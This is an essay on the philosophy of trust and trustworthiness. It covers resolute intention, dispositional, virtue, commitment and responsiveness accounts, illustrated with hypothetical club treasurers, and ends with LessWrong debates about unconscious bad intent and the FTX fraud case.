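Defenders of resolute intention hold that it can be rational to drink the toxin. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), described a resolute chooser, who picks the best plan they could carry through and then acts on it because they have chosen it. The plan of intending to drink and then drinking yields a million dollars and a bad day, which is far better than good health and no money. David Gauthier also judged such plans as a whole. On this approach, a person should not reconsider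 the plan in the afternoon, because people who do that never get the money.

Bratman also defended the stability of intentions, but less strongly than McClennen. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he based much of that stability on sensible habits about when to reconsider, and he thought McClennen's more general policy came too close to rule worship. In his later essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he asks how the person will feel, once the plan is over, about having followed through. Someone who resolved to stop after one glass of wine will probably be glad the next morning that they did, while someone who drank the toxin with the million already in the bank will wish they hadn't. Bratman's test seems to capture the difference between strength of will and stubbornness, though McClennen could reply that a person who passes it ends up poorer in the toxin case.

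A trustor wants to know whether the trustee will follow through, and she doesn't need to settle who is right about rationality. If he will follow through because he is resolute, his resoluteness is itself a standing disposition, so the defence of resolute intention supports much of the dispositional view. Intentions still matter, because a resolute person who plans to rob the club is worse than an irresolute one with the same plan. The members therefore also need to know what he is resolved to do.

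### Dispositions that do not show

People who rely on a standing disposition can be let down too, sometimes without the disposition going away. C. B. Martin's *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) describes a device called an electro-fink, attached to a live wire. A live wire is one that would pass a current if a conductor touched it. The device detects any contact and instantly makes the wire dead, so the wire is live until something touches it but would pass no current if touched. Martin also considered the reverse case, in which the device makes a dead wire live on contact, so the wire would pass a current if touched even though it is dead until then.

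Mark Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) added cases in which the disposition itself doesn't change. One is what philosophers call masking, as when packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Johnston also imagined an angel who finds a sturdy gold chalice so garish that he means to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would break if dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the angel would be the one breaking it.

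Each case has a human counterpart. If Ben misses a deadline because the bank sent him the wrong statements, the bank has masked his disposition, and he may be as trustworthy as ever. Kelp and Simion want their account to allow that a bad environment can make people fail without making them untrustworthy. Carl resembles the chalice. His books balance every month only because of the auditor, who plays the same role as the angel.

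So neither a single lapse nor a clean record is conclusive evidence about a disposition. Probability gives a further reason to tolerate occasional lapses. If Ben has a 99 per cent chance of getting the books right each month, and the months are independent, his chance of 36 clean months in a row is only about 70 per cent. A treasurer with a 90 per cent chance each month would have about a 2 per cent chance of the same record. A clean record of that length is therefore good evidence against a weak disposition, though only in the conditions that produced it.

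People may too easily excuse every failure as a case of masking. In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter draws on Ernest Sosa to explain more exactly what a failure reveals. Drivers keep their basic skill while asleep or drunk, but to drive well they must also be in proper shape (awake and sober) and in a proper situation (with decent light and roads). Likewise, a prosecutor who is drugged and locked in the courthouse basement without her papers is bound to lose, but she still knows how to prosecute, unlike a colleague who wouldn't know what to do even in court. To test an ability, one asks how the person would do in proper shape and in a proper situation.

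That works well for skill but only partly for trust, because a trustee is often responsible for being in proper shape. A treasurer who is regularly drunk when the bills fall due still knows how to pay them, but the members would be right not to trust him to. The electro-fink is a bigger problem. Suppose a treasurer is sincerely honest, but his honesty would vanish the moment he saw a large sum unguarded. Perhaps he is honest now, as the wire is live now, but a club with a large sum to protect needs to know what he would do when he saw the money.

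### Whether untrustworthiness is a vice

Karen Jones objects to treating trustworthiness as a virtue. If it were one, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nothing can require people to show a vice. But people must sometimes be untrustworthy, because two people may count on someone for incompatible things, and being trustworthy towards one then means being untrustworthy towards the other.

Defenders of virtue can easily answer the simplest version of the objection. Justice can require an honest person to lie, and nobody concludes that honesty is not a virtue. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* replies with the case of a spy who works for a liberation army inside a genocidal enemy. Justice may require the spy to lie, though honesty never could. But trustworthiness itself requires the spy to let down the enemy commanders who are counting on the spy, because the liberation army is counting on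 the spy to do exactly that, so the conflict is internal to the supposed virtue. The conflict also differs from having too little money to help two needy people, since the commanders want the genocide to succeed and the army wants it to fail.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Potter could reply that the spy disappoints the commanders' trust without being untrustworthy, or that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense and not in the full one. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Trust* mention that Karen Frost-Arnold goes further and holds that the virtue of trustworthiness sometimes requires betrayal. These replies defend trustworthiness as a virtue, but they make it less relevant to what most trustors want to know. A commander who asks whether the spy is trustworthy is asking about the specific sense, in which the spy is not trustworthy.

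Competence raises another difficulty for the virtue view. A kind and scrupulous person who can't add would be an untrustworthy treasurer, but being bad at arithmetic isn't a moral failing. A defender of the view can reply that a fully trustworthy person would know their limits and turn the job down, which good character plausibly requires.

Kelp and Simion avoid Jones's objection more easily. They don't treat being trustworthy to do X as a virtue, so it isn't odd for a good person to lack it. The spy has obligations as an officer in the enemy army, in the same sense that the thief has obligations to a client, and has almost no disposition to fulfil them. Kelp and Simion can therefore call the spy untrustworthy as an officer while accepting, as a separate moral judgement, that this is admirable.

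### Fear, and what holds a disposition in place

Their account has more trouble with people who behave well out of fear. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* argues that frightened people keep track of what others expect of them only because it tells them how to avoid punishment. When they are sure that no punishment will follow, they stop responding to those expectations, even if they are as frightened of the person as before. The draft also argues that a category covering anyone who will do X, whether from fear, habit, vanity or kindness, is useless because its members have nothing else in common, so nobody could work out how to encourage more people to join it.

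The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the sexist employer to illustrate Kelp and Simion's reply. He meets his obligation to treat his staff well, but norms against sexism also oblige him to do so for the right reasons, and he doesn't. He is therefore trustworthy in how he treats his staff but not in his reasons for it. People who call him untrustworthy overall may have both obligations in mind.

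This argument depends on there being an obligation to have the right reasons. There is plausibly one against sexism, but it is much less plausible that a treasurer has an obligation to balance the books out of love for the members. If Carl has no such obligation, he meets all of his obligations while the audits last. If he does have one, the account must include motives after all, as part of what people owe each other.

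Perhaps the account should allow that a trustworthy person may act partly from fear. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that where a norm binds strangers, people may trust them to follow it without evidence about them in particular, as drivers trust one another to stop at red lights. One of their reasons for thinking that such norms hold is that people punish those who break them, if only by honking or glaring. If fear of glares made a driver untrustworthy, few drivers would be trustworthy. Carl differs from these drivers because little of his good conduct would remain without the auditor. The account could reflect this by measuring his disposition over a wider range of conditions, including months when nobody checks. Carl would then score badly, as most people think he should. Defenders of the account would still have to explain why those months belong in the range, and a philosopher who cares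 about motives will suspect them of including the months to get the right answer about Carl.

Motives also seem to explain why dispositions hold. A glass is fragile because of the way its material is bonded, and something in Ben must likewise explain why he keeps doing what his roles require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point for the virtue view, on which fully trustworthy people are so dependable because trustworthiness is ingrained in their character. This doesn't show that the explanation is what makes trust fitting. Someone packing glass and porcelain may not care that they are fragile for different reasons, but to know whether a cup will survive the oven, they need to know what it is made of. A member who wants to know whether Ben's carefulness extends to the reserve fund has to ask why he is careful. Pride in his work seems more likely to extend that far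 than a dislike of untidy columns.

This view assumes that people have fairly stable dispositions, which situationists dispute on the basis of psychological experiments. They also suggest that morality could stay much as it is without such dispositions. D'Cruz (2015) argues against this suggestion in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*.

### Trust as a performance

Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, thinks the discussion is lopsided because philosophers have studied the trustor's trusting and the trustee's trustworthiness much more than what the trustee does with the trust. On Carter's view, a trustor aims for the trustee to succeed through being trustworthy. Suppose someone lends money to a trustworthy friend. If bad luck prevents the friend from repaying it, the lender's aim is not met, despite the friend's good character. Carter thinks the aim is also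 not met if the friend repays this loan only because somebody has threatened him. The lender has the money back and was right about the friend, but the repayment didn't come from the friend's trustworthiness.

The same standard applies to the trustor. Carter compares trusting to archery, in which a shot can hit the target by luck or through skill. Someone in a village of tricksters who happens to trust the only honest inhabitant has trusted successfully but not competently. In another example, Inspector Pazzi relies on a museum curator, Dr. Fell, to help catch an art thief, knowing that Fell has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover, and Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray the inspector. It lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi judged competently, but he got what he wanted because of the coin flip rather than his judgement. Cooperation goes best when the trustor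 succeeds through competent trusting and the trustee through trustworthiness.

This improves on a purely dispositional view in at least one respect. It explains what is unsatisfactory about Carl's 36 balanced months even while the audits continue, since he keeps honest books each month out of fear of the auditor. It also gives the members something to regret if the auditor has watched Anna so closely that her care for them could never make a difference.

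It is less helpful to a club choosing a treasurer. Carter accepts that people deciding whom to trust look for someone trustworthy, and at that stage there is no performance to assess. Even a later performance may not reveal the motive, since a lender receives the same amount whether the borrower repays out of honesty or under threat. Pazzi would likewise have had to see the coin to know what lay behind the conduct.

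## The view that trust rests on commitments or on responsiveness to being relied on

Club members may know little about their treasurer's feelings or character, but they know that he agreed to look after the money. Some philosophers think such facts distinguish trust from reliance. Katherine Hawley asks what the trustee has a commitment to do, while Karen Jones, in her later work, asks whether the trustee treats others' reliance as a reason to act. On these accounts, a trustworthy person doesn't need a particular motive or virtue.

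### Expecting something of someone

Holton took an early step in this direction with his account of the participant stance. Someone who relies on people from this stance treats them as responsible and is ready to feel betrayed, but doesn't have to credit them with any particular motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that this leaves it unclear when feeling betrayed is justified, since people sometimes fail by accident.

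Hawley objected that people can rely on someone from the participant stance without trusting them. She imagines that her partner comes to rely on her to make him dinner every night. He sees her as responsible and may well be grateful. But she has never committed to cooking every night, and he may know that she would hate for dinner to become a matter of trust between them. If she doesn't make dinner one evening, he has no reason to feel betrayed.

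Margaret Urban Walker (2006) developed Holton's idea by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. People can expect that someone will do something, as they expect rain, or they can expect it of someone, meaning that the person ought to do it. She thought trust involves the second kind. Walker allowed trustworthy people many motives, including goodwill, pride in a role and even "fear of penalties for poor performance". She could therefore call Carl trustworthy while the audits last, though Baier would not. One point in favour of her view is that even a member who had always known why Carl kept honest books would feel wronged by him, and not just unlucky, if he stole from the club.

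Hawley thought this still left a question open. The partner may expect her to make dinner, and the members expect Carl to keep honest books, but only the members seem entitled to their expectation. A theory of trust should explain why.

### Commitments

Hawley (2014, 2019) explains this by saying that Carl has a commitment and she doesn't. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to doing it and to rely on them to meet it. If Hawley had promised to cook on Fridays, her partner could trust her to do so.

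Hawley uses "commitment" very broadly. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and people can acquire them from roles and circumstances without wanting them. The commitment doesn't have to be to the trustor. If a friend promises Hawley's daughter a lift home from a party, Hawley can trust the friend to provide it. The friend doesn't have to be motivated by the commitment, and might be driving that way anyway. Hawley writes that acting in accordance with one's commitment, "regardless of motive", is enough to be trustworthy in some respect.

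Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, gives a political example that fits this view well. A candidate promises in her manifesto to legalise gay marriage, but only to improve her reputation. She has never heard of the voter who is counting on her. If she drops the promise in office, the voter can surely complain of betrayal, even though he never thought she bore him any goodwill. Festenstein (2019), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, also argues that commitments give the better account of trust in politics.

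Hawley denies that obligations could replace commitments as the basis of trust. In her example, two armed strangers meet in a desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows that anything goes. Each has a moral obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has promised anything, even implicitly. She thinks that a traveller who shoots shows many vices but not untrustworthiness. Kelp and Simion, who define trustworthiness by obligations, would presumably disagree. In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant (2022) replies that Hawley has shown only that trust would be inappropriate in the desert. A naive traveller might still trust the stranger because he believes that fellow travellers shouldn't shoot one another. This is a fair point about what trust is, but someone deciding whom to trust wants to know when trust is appropriate, and on that question the example still supports Hawley.

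Tallant has a better objection to her definition as worded. Elizabeth orders food for an important work dinner and then learns that the company, though sincere, is hopelessly incompetent. It is too late to make other plans, so she keeps relying on a delivery she no longer expects. She believes the company has a commitment to deliver and relies on it to do so, but she has plainly stopped trusting it. A simple fix is to require that the trustor also believe the trustee will come through. Tallant's own account includes such a belief, as does a version of the commitment account that Kelsall has since proposed.

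In her 2019 book, *How to Be Trustworthy*, Hawley adds that trustworthy people are careful about which commitments they take on. Someone who says yes to everybody will let some of them down, however sincere she is. This helps with conflicts like the one that was a problem for the virtue view. Kelsall imagines that Van Helsing, the vampire hunter in *Dracula*, has vowed to protect both Jonathan and Mina Harker and can save only one of them. If he rightly saves Mina, Jonathan could still complain of betrayal. Perhaps nobody should blame Van Helsing for his choice, but he could have been more careful about making both vows.

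A commitment can also leave a trustee unsure what to do. In Shemmer's example, someone agrees to look after her friends' baby for two hours and warns them that she has a train to catch half an hour after that. The friends don't come back. She could miss an important meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour she hardly knows, or take the baby to London. Hawley says people should honour the spirit of their commitments, but Shemmer points out that this leaves all three options open. He thinks the trustworthy course is, roughly, to do what the parents would have wanted, given their aim, if they had foreseen the situation. A defender of commitments could adopt this standard, but it would be an addition to the account.

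All three treasurers have the same commitment to keep honest books. On Hawley's account, members who know about the audits can therefore trust Carl with the books while the audits last, and a theft would still be a betrayal because he would be breaking his commitment. The account usefully preserves the difference between betrayal and disappointment without appealing to his motives. But the members can't tell from the commitment whether he will keep it.

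### Distrust

Hawley developed her account partly by thinking about distrust, which other philosophers had mostly treated as an afterthought. In *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (2016), she separates distrust from other ways of lacking trust. She doesn't trust her neighbour to write her book chapter, but she doesn't distrust her either, because the neighbour never offered to write it. If the neighbour offers to look after the garden, Hawley may not know whether to trust her. But if the neighbour promises to turn her music off at midnight, and always breaks such promises, Hawley distrusts her. In 2014, Hawley had defined distrusting someone as believing that she has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it.

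This definition explains why people can distrust someone who is careless but means no harm, and why they need not distrust an enemy. Hawley imagines an honourable person who bears her ill will and campaigns to have her imprisoned. She can't rely on this person's help, but she may have no reason to distrust someone so honest and open about it.

The definition covers too much, though. Tallant describes a shopper who is sure an online retailer would deliver a present by Christmas but buys it from a local shop to support local business. The shopper recognises the retailer's commitment and doesn't rely on it, but feels no distrust. One could count non-reliance as distrust only when it stems from doubt that the other party will meet the commitment.

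The amended definition of distrust doesn't deal with a case from D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*. A financier buys insurance that will pay him if certain borrowers default. He believes that they have a commitment to repay, but he doesn't rely on them to do it because he expects them to fail. The definition implies that he distrusts the borrowers, which sounds wrong when he is hoping they will default. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to other people as a threat. If so, it involves more than beliefs about commitments and whether people will keep them. However, the case doesn't damage Hawley's account of trust, which correctly implies that the financier doesn't trust the borrowers.

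Tallant proposes that people distrust others only when they are unsure whether the others will do what they ought. On this view, if Hawley is certain that her neighbour's music will go on past midnight, she only lacks trust in her neighbour, and does not distrust them. Most people in her position would probably say that they distrust the neighbour.

### The shipwrecked sailor

A more serious objection to the commitment account is that people can feel their trust has been betrayed even when no commitment was broken. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, discusses a case from Judith Herman's *Trauma and Recovery*. A navy veteran had been in the water for about twelve hours after his ship sank when a destroyer from his own side arrived. The crew first rescued the officers, who were already relatively safe in lifeboats. The eight or nine men clinging to the veteran's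 raft had to wait another six or seven hours, and some of them drowned. In therapy, this upset him more than the attack itself had. He knew that the navy's rule was to rescue officers first, and the crew had followed it, but he still felt betrayed. Kirton also describes two people who agree to a sexual relationship with no strings attached, one of whom then feels betrayed when the other sees someone else.

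Hawley could reply that the navy also had an implicit commitment to rescue its ordinary sailors. Kirton calls this reply ad hoc because it assumes there must be a commitment wherever someone trusts. He also doubts that an implicit commitment could hold despite an explicit one to do the opposite. His objection is convincing for the lovers, who had disclaimed the very thing that one of them later minded, but less so for the navy. A rule about who goes first doesn't cancel a navy's commitment to save all its people, and leaving men to drown while emptying the lifeboats looks like a breach of that commitment.

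One could also reply that the lover feels betrayed although nobody has betrayed him. Kirton accepts that this can happen, but he thinks an account of trust should explain the feeling. His explanation is that people need secure attachments to one another and to groups, and feel betrayed when someone's conduct shows that they don't matter. Agreements have only a limited effect on this need. The veteran had discovered that his own side considered him expendable, and knowing the rule beforehand didn't make that any easier to bear.

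Kirton may well be right about the psychology, but Hawley is asking when trust is fitting. She can accept that the lover's trust was real and still deny that it was appropriate.

Kirton also argues that commitments depend on the vulnerability that Hawley uses them to explain. Suppose a man promises to bring a colleague a CD of his self-produced album, mistakenly believing that she wants to hear it. If he forgets, she can't seriously hold it against him. Kirton concludes that commitments bind people partly because someone cares, in the way a trustor does, whether they keep them. The example is persuasive about unwanted favours, but it probably doesn't extend to the duties of an office, since a treasurer still owes honest accounts to a member who has lost all interest in the club.

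### Treating reliance as a reason

Jones gave up her goodwill theory but kept the idea that a trustworthy person responds to being counted on. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* sets out her later view. People count on something when they build into their plans an expectation that will leave them worse off if it is false. They can count on a river to stay within its banks, but the river can't take this into account. Share traders do take one another's expectations into account, but only to get ahead of them. People can also notice that someone is counting on them and treat that as a reason to do what they are being counted on to do. Jones thinks the concepts of trust and trustworthiness exist to pick out this response and encourage it.

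She defines B as trustworthy towards A in some domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and would take the fact that A was counting on B as a compelling reason to act. As in her early theory, other reasons can outweigh this one, but not easily.

Jones doesn't require a particular motive, since people can have different motives for treating someone's reliance on them as a reason to act. A friend may do so out of affection, and a doctor because she is conscientious about her patients. The trustee also doesn't have to think "she's counting on me" each time. Much of what trustworthy people do is routine, and they may need to think about being counted on only when they are tempted to break that routine.

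Anna passes this test if the members' reliance weighs heavily enough with her against the needs of a friend in trouble. Ben probably passes too, if his idea of a treasurer's role includes the people who depend on it. Carl fails, as does anyone who acts only out of fear. People who act only out of self-interest fail in the same way, and Jones shows this with an example from *The Brothers Karamazov* that Hardin had used. An army officer lends regimental money to a merchant called Trifonov, and both profit from the arrangement. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that there ever was an arrangement, because the officer's reliance had never been a reason for him to repay it.

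So Jones asks for more than Hawley does. Her view is also closer to a motive theory than it may seem, since it excludes anyone who is indifferent or hostile to the trustor. But the trustor's reliance doesn't have to be the trustee's ultimate motive, which may be love or duty.

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2017) hold a similar view with a stricter condition. They think a trustor expects the "manifest fact" of her reliance to weigh with the trustee, so she has to make her reliance clear to him. This leaves out much of what people ordinarily call trust. Suppose a club member plans to withdraw his deposit in June and has told nobody. He seems to trust Ben to have the money ready, but a plan Ben doesn't know about can't weigh with him. Baier thinks people trust one another without realising it all the time. Hawley's account covers the case easily, because Ben has a commitment to look after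 the members' deposits whether or not he knows who is relying on it. Jones's account may cover it too. She requires trustworthy people to be reasonably good at recognising who is counting on them and for what, and Ben can recognise that depositors count on him without knowing any one depositor's plans.

### How trust can produce trustworthiness

If being relied on gives a trustee a reason to act, the trustor can supply that reason by trusting. Suppose the members give Ben sole access to the reserve fund and tell him that they are counting on him. He now has a reason to leave the money alone that he wouldn't have had if he had stumbled on the password. If he responds to such reasons, the members' trust has made him more likely to do what they hope. Jones sees the same process in moral education, when adults try to teach children to respond to other people's reliance by pointing it out to them.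 But Hawley notes that trusting people can tug at their consciences and impose responsibilities on them, which is one reason they don't always welcome it.

Pettit had earlier suggested a less high-minded mechanism, which he called the cunning of trust. People like others to think well of them. By trusting someone openly, a trustor shows a good opinion of him, which he stands to lose if he lets her down. This could work on people with no great concern for the trustor. But if they only want a good reputation, Jones's argument about self-interest seems to apply to them too, because they will have no reason to do what they were trusted to do when nobody would find out that they had failed.

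Open trust has other limits. McGeer and Pettit distinguish between how dependable a person's response to trust is (the range of situations in which it occurs) and how durable it is (how well it withstands disruption). Kelsall's example is a strongman who can lift heavy weights almost anywhere but runs away if he sees a mouse. Ben might respond sincerely to the members' trust and still accept a large enough bribe. Carl would take the same announcement about the reserve fund to mean that nobody was watching.

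A trustor can't always settle the evidence before deciding whether to trust, because her decision may change what the other person does. That doesn't make trust fitting whenever it might do some good. Jones compares trust with fear, in that fear fits dangerous things and trust fits trustworthy people. She leaves open whether someone could have good reason to trust a person who isn't trustworthy yet. Parents who lend the car to an unreliable teenager may have such a reason.

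### Whether the relationship decides

Kelsall's main aim is to explain why people care about motives, without making motives part of trust itself. In one of his cases, Charlie promises to keep John's secret. John thinks they are close friends, but Charlie dislikes him and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. Charlie seems to have kept his commitment, but few people would call him trustworthy.

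According to Kelsall, whenever people trust someone to do something, they also trust them as something, such as a friend, a doctor or a stranger. John trusts Charlie as a friend, and friends are supposed to act out of goodwill, so Charlie falls short of that trust. In Kelsall's contrasting example, a devout Christian vows to help a beggar. The beggar knows that she feels no goodwill towards him and will help only because she thinks it is her duty, but he can still trust her as a Christian. On this proposal, Baier's goodwill account fits trust between friends but not trust in general.

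Kelsall answers the complaint that he has reintroduced motives into the commitment account by arguing that skills work in the same way. Charlie needs discretion because the task requires it, but nobody thinks discretion is part of the definition of trust.

The proposal explains much of the disagreement, because goodwill looks essential in cases about friends and irrelevant in cases about surgeons, politicians and strangers. But people can still disagree about what a particular relationship requires. The members of a large club may want only honest books from their treasurer, in which case Carl is good enough as long as the audits continue. In a club of old friends, the members may expect him to care about them. Some clubs are a bit of both, and Kelsall's distinction clarifies what their members might disagree about but doesn't settle it.

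It is also unclear how well the proposal fits the commitment account. Kelsall suggests that Charlie may not have kept his commitment, if that commitment was to keep the secret out of goodwill. Commitments about motives are odd, since people can't feel goodwill just by deciding to. People do seem to make such commitments sometimes, as in wedding vows, but a friend who promised to keep a secret would normally think he had promised only to keep quiet.

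Renfield, Dracula's servant, obeys his master out of fear and a desire for immortality, and Kelsall stipulates that these motives are strong enough never to fail. Van Helsing cares about his friends but might, in some very unlikely situation, desert them. Kelsall accepts the awkward result that Renfield is the more trustworthy of the two, in the sense that he is more certain to do what his master trusts him to do. Kelsall still thinks that trust between friends is of a finer quality. John could go on relying on Charlie's silence after learning the truth, but he would feel that he had lost something.

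He adds that goodwill generally makes trust last longer. Dracula has to keep Renfield frightened and hopeful, whereas Van Helsing's friends only have to need his help. This is a claim about how people behave, so an example in which fear is assumed never to fail can't test it. In Bram Stoker's novel, Renfield does fail Dracula, who kills him for it.

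## Whether bad intent has to be conscious

Carl knows that the auditor is the reason he keeps honest books, but many people understand their own motives less well. Suppose another club has a treasurer, Dan, who sincerely thinks he serves the members well. Over three years he has made eleven mistakes in his expense claims, all in his own favour. He never decided to cheat anyone. If trust depends on motives, the members will want to know whether Dan's are bad, and he may not know himself.

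Since 2017, several writers on LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason better, have argued about cases of this kind. People on the forum often call themselves rationalists, and many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The dispute began with quarrels inside the two communities and later extended to a multibillion-dollar fraud.

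### Good faith as a public good

Nate Soares wrote *Assuming Positive Intent* (2017) for friends who had begun to doubt that the people they were talking to meant well. He counted motives such as curiosity, or a wish to get an important point across, as good intentions, as opposed to a wish to embarrass or manipulate the other person. He thought people often see malice where there is none. When he was younger, he assumed that others were malicious if they did things he would have done only out of malice. He later learned that well-meaning people can do such things because they see the world differently or feel insecure.

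Soares regarded the ability to expect good intentions as a public good that accusations deplete. If two people each think the other has made a mistake, they can look for it together. Once one of them thinks the other is an adversary, the conversation tends to break down, often permanently. He advised people to ask what would have to be true for the other person's actions to seem justified, and said that public accusations of ill intent are "usually false".

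His advice was for small communities with a lot of trust, and it didn't cover criticism of people's judgement, beliefs or actions. He also accepted that instinct can lead people with good intentions to seek status or power. His critics were mostly worried about such people, so the later argument is more about whether to call their conduct ill-intentioned than about whether it happens.

Soares's evidence was his own experience, and he offered to bet that he could talk to anyone on either side of a conflict in the community and describe their intentions in terms that they would endorse and that an impartial observer would find accurate and praiseworthy. The bet is a reasonable test of conscious intentions, but Dan might well pass it. He would endorse a flattering description of what he was trying to do, and an observer who hadn't seen the expense claims would have no reason to doubt it.

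### Marketing that nobody meant to mislead

Ben Hoffman soon replied in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017). He had been criticising effective altruist organisations for misleading the public, and he often heard, in effect, that they had never held a secret meeting and decided to lie. He thought this missed the point, and explained why using the example of a firm that tunes its marketing by A/B testing.

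In an A/B test, a firm shows two versions of an advertisement to different customers, keeps the one that sells more, and then tests it against another. Suppose a vitamin company tests ten slogans this way, and only two are true. If truth makes no difference to sales, the winner has a one in five chance of being true. The real odds are probably worse, because a false slogan can promise more, and "stops colds" will outsell "contains vitamin C". Because the company selects slogans only by sales, it can end up using a false one without anyone planning a lie or even noticing that the slogan is false.

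Hoffman concluded that people can't prove they are honest just by showing that they never planned to deceive. Someone is honest only if something holds their statements to the truth, and he thought observers shouldn't assume that anything does. After publishing the post, he changed "behavior" in its title to "disposition", which fits the example better. The firm is disposed to use a false slogan whenever it sells better. Outsiders can learn this by comparing the slogans with the tablets, without knowing what anyone at the firm was thinking.

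The example is convincing about the disposition, but it still involves some conscious choice, because somebody decided to pick slogans by sales alone and not to check them. Unlike Anscombe's man at the pump, who knew about the poison, that person doesn't know the slogan is false, but they chose a method by which they would never find out. Dan is a harder case because he didn't choose any method.

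Hoffman also argued that suspicion of bad faith is too common to be wrong most of the time, since evolution should have made people fairly good at judging one another. A commenter answered that fear is oversensitive too, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. Another reply was that free riders may be rare because people are so quick to challenge them. Both replies could be right, in which case most accusations might be false but the habit of making them might still do some good.

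Hoffman didn't think acting in bad faith made anyone a bad person. He said in the discussion that he especially wanted to avoid people ganging up on individuals who had said misleading things and replacing them, while leaving the incentives unchanged.

### Algorithmic intent

In 2020 Zack Davis, another writer on LessWrong, proposed the term "algorithmic intent" for aims like the vitamin firm's. Someone has an algorithmic intent to bring about a result if their behaviour systematically steers towards it, whether or not they are conscious of wanting it. Davis kept the word "intent" because it helps with prediction. It can be easier to foresee what people will do from what their behaviour achieves, and keeps achieving despite obstacles, than from a detailed account of their psychology.

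He drew on Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's *The Elephant in the Brain*, a book about motives that people hide from others and from themselves. One of its examples is primates that comb dirt and parasites out of one another's fur. This keeps them clean, but they groom for longer than hygiene requires, and they mostly groom others rather than themselves. Species with more fur don't groom more, but species that live in larger social groups do. Simler and Hanson infer that grooming also builds alliances, because an animal that gives up time to groom another gives it a reason to trust the groomer, and that this can work without the animals understanding it.

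Davis's main human example is a father who wants a calm and honest talk with his unruly teenage son but loses control and threatens him. The father didn't plan to, but he is likely to lose control just when staying calm isn't getting him what he wants, and threats are a way of getting it. Davis contrasts this with someone who adds 143 and 28, forgets to carry the one, and gets 161. The slip serves no purpose, and knowing what the person wants wouldn't help predict it. If somebody points it out, the person says "oops" and corrects the answer to 171.

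The contrast suggests two tests: whether a person's wishes help to predict their errors, and whether the errors continue after someone has pointed them out. Dan does badly on the first. If his mistakes were as likely to cost him money as to gain him some, all eleven would favour him only about once in two thousand cases. But this pattern doesn't require a plan, even an unconscious one. He may make mistakes in both directions but recheck only the totals that seem too low. His checking would then filter his expense claims as A/B testing filters slogans, leaving only the errors in his favour. The second test can't be applied yet, because nobody has told him about the errors.

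One reader objected that, on Davis's account, a pale-skinned person "intends" to catch more vitamin D from the sun, even if they have never heard of vitamin D. Another reader replied using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that attributing goals to something makes sense only if it predicts the thing's behavior better than simpler methods do. Pale skin doesn't meet that condition, because it has no other way of getting the vitamin if the person stops going out in the sun.

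That deals with skin, but people still strongly associate the word "intent" with blame. Davis compared his usage to calling ice a form of water, which does no harm as long as speakers make clear when they mean the liquid. But few people gain from confusing ice with liquid water, whereas someone who wants a rival out of the club has good reason to say "intent" and leave off "algorithmic".

### Patterns of harm after Bankman-Fried

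In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, leaving customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism. Some effective altruists thought he had used the movement to launder his reputation, while others thought he had sincerely tried to do good and had been reckless.

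Soares (2023), in *Enemies vs Malefactors*, thought that most people who exploit a community aren't explicitly malicious, even in the privacy of their own minds. In his view, they tell themselves that what they are doing is fine, and they drift towards whatever the community can give them. He suggested the word "malefactor" for anyone who repeatedly causes harm, whatever they intend, and advised communities to use their stronger defences against such people. He thought debates about malice were mostly "recreation", except where someone is plainly a spy or a declared enemy.

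Soares's two posts are easier to reconcile than they first appear, even though in 2017 he called it very wrong to treat harmful actions and ill intentions alike. In both he thinks conscious malice is rare, and in the earlier one he left everyone free to criticise conduct. A community could follow both posts by banning someone for a pattern of harm without calling them malicious.

He did become less reassured by good intentions. In 2017 he said that ill-intentioned people often admit it when asked. By 2023 he expected most harmful people to be sincere, or nearly so, in which case asking them would reveal little. He admitted that he didn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without also hurting innocent people.

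A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The court found overwhelming evidence that he had defrauded FTX's customers "knowingly and intentionally", according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. He had wanted to tell the jury more about his belief that his investments would pay off, but the court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove he intended his customers to lose money, as Molly White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. He has since asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

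The ruling counts heavily against the theory that he never set out to deceive anyone, and it makes him a weaker example of harm without conscious intent than he may have seemed in early 2023. But it doesn't settle his motive. He may have knowingly deceived his customers, as one theory holds, and also hoped to do a great deal of good with their money, as the rival theory holds. For a customer deciding whether to leave savings with FTX, his intention to deceive mattered much more than his motive, because a customer who knew only that he hoped to do good would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

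### Hidden motives as the ordinary case

In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis (2023) defines bad faith as acting on reasons other than the ones a person presents, so it doesn't require ill will. A soldier in uniform who shoots at the enemy is acting in good faith, because he is doing what he appears to be doing. A soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots is acting in bad faith. Davis thinks hidden motives of this kind are everywhere, and that it makes little sense to treat an accusation of bad faith as an outrage or to banish everyone who has a hidden agenda.

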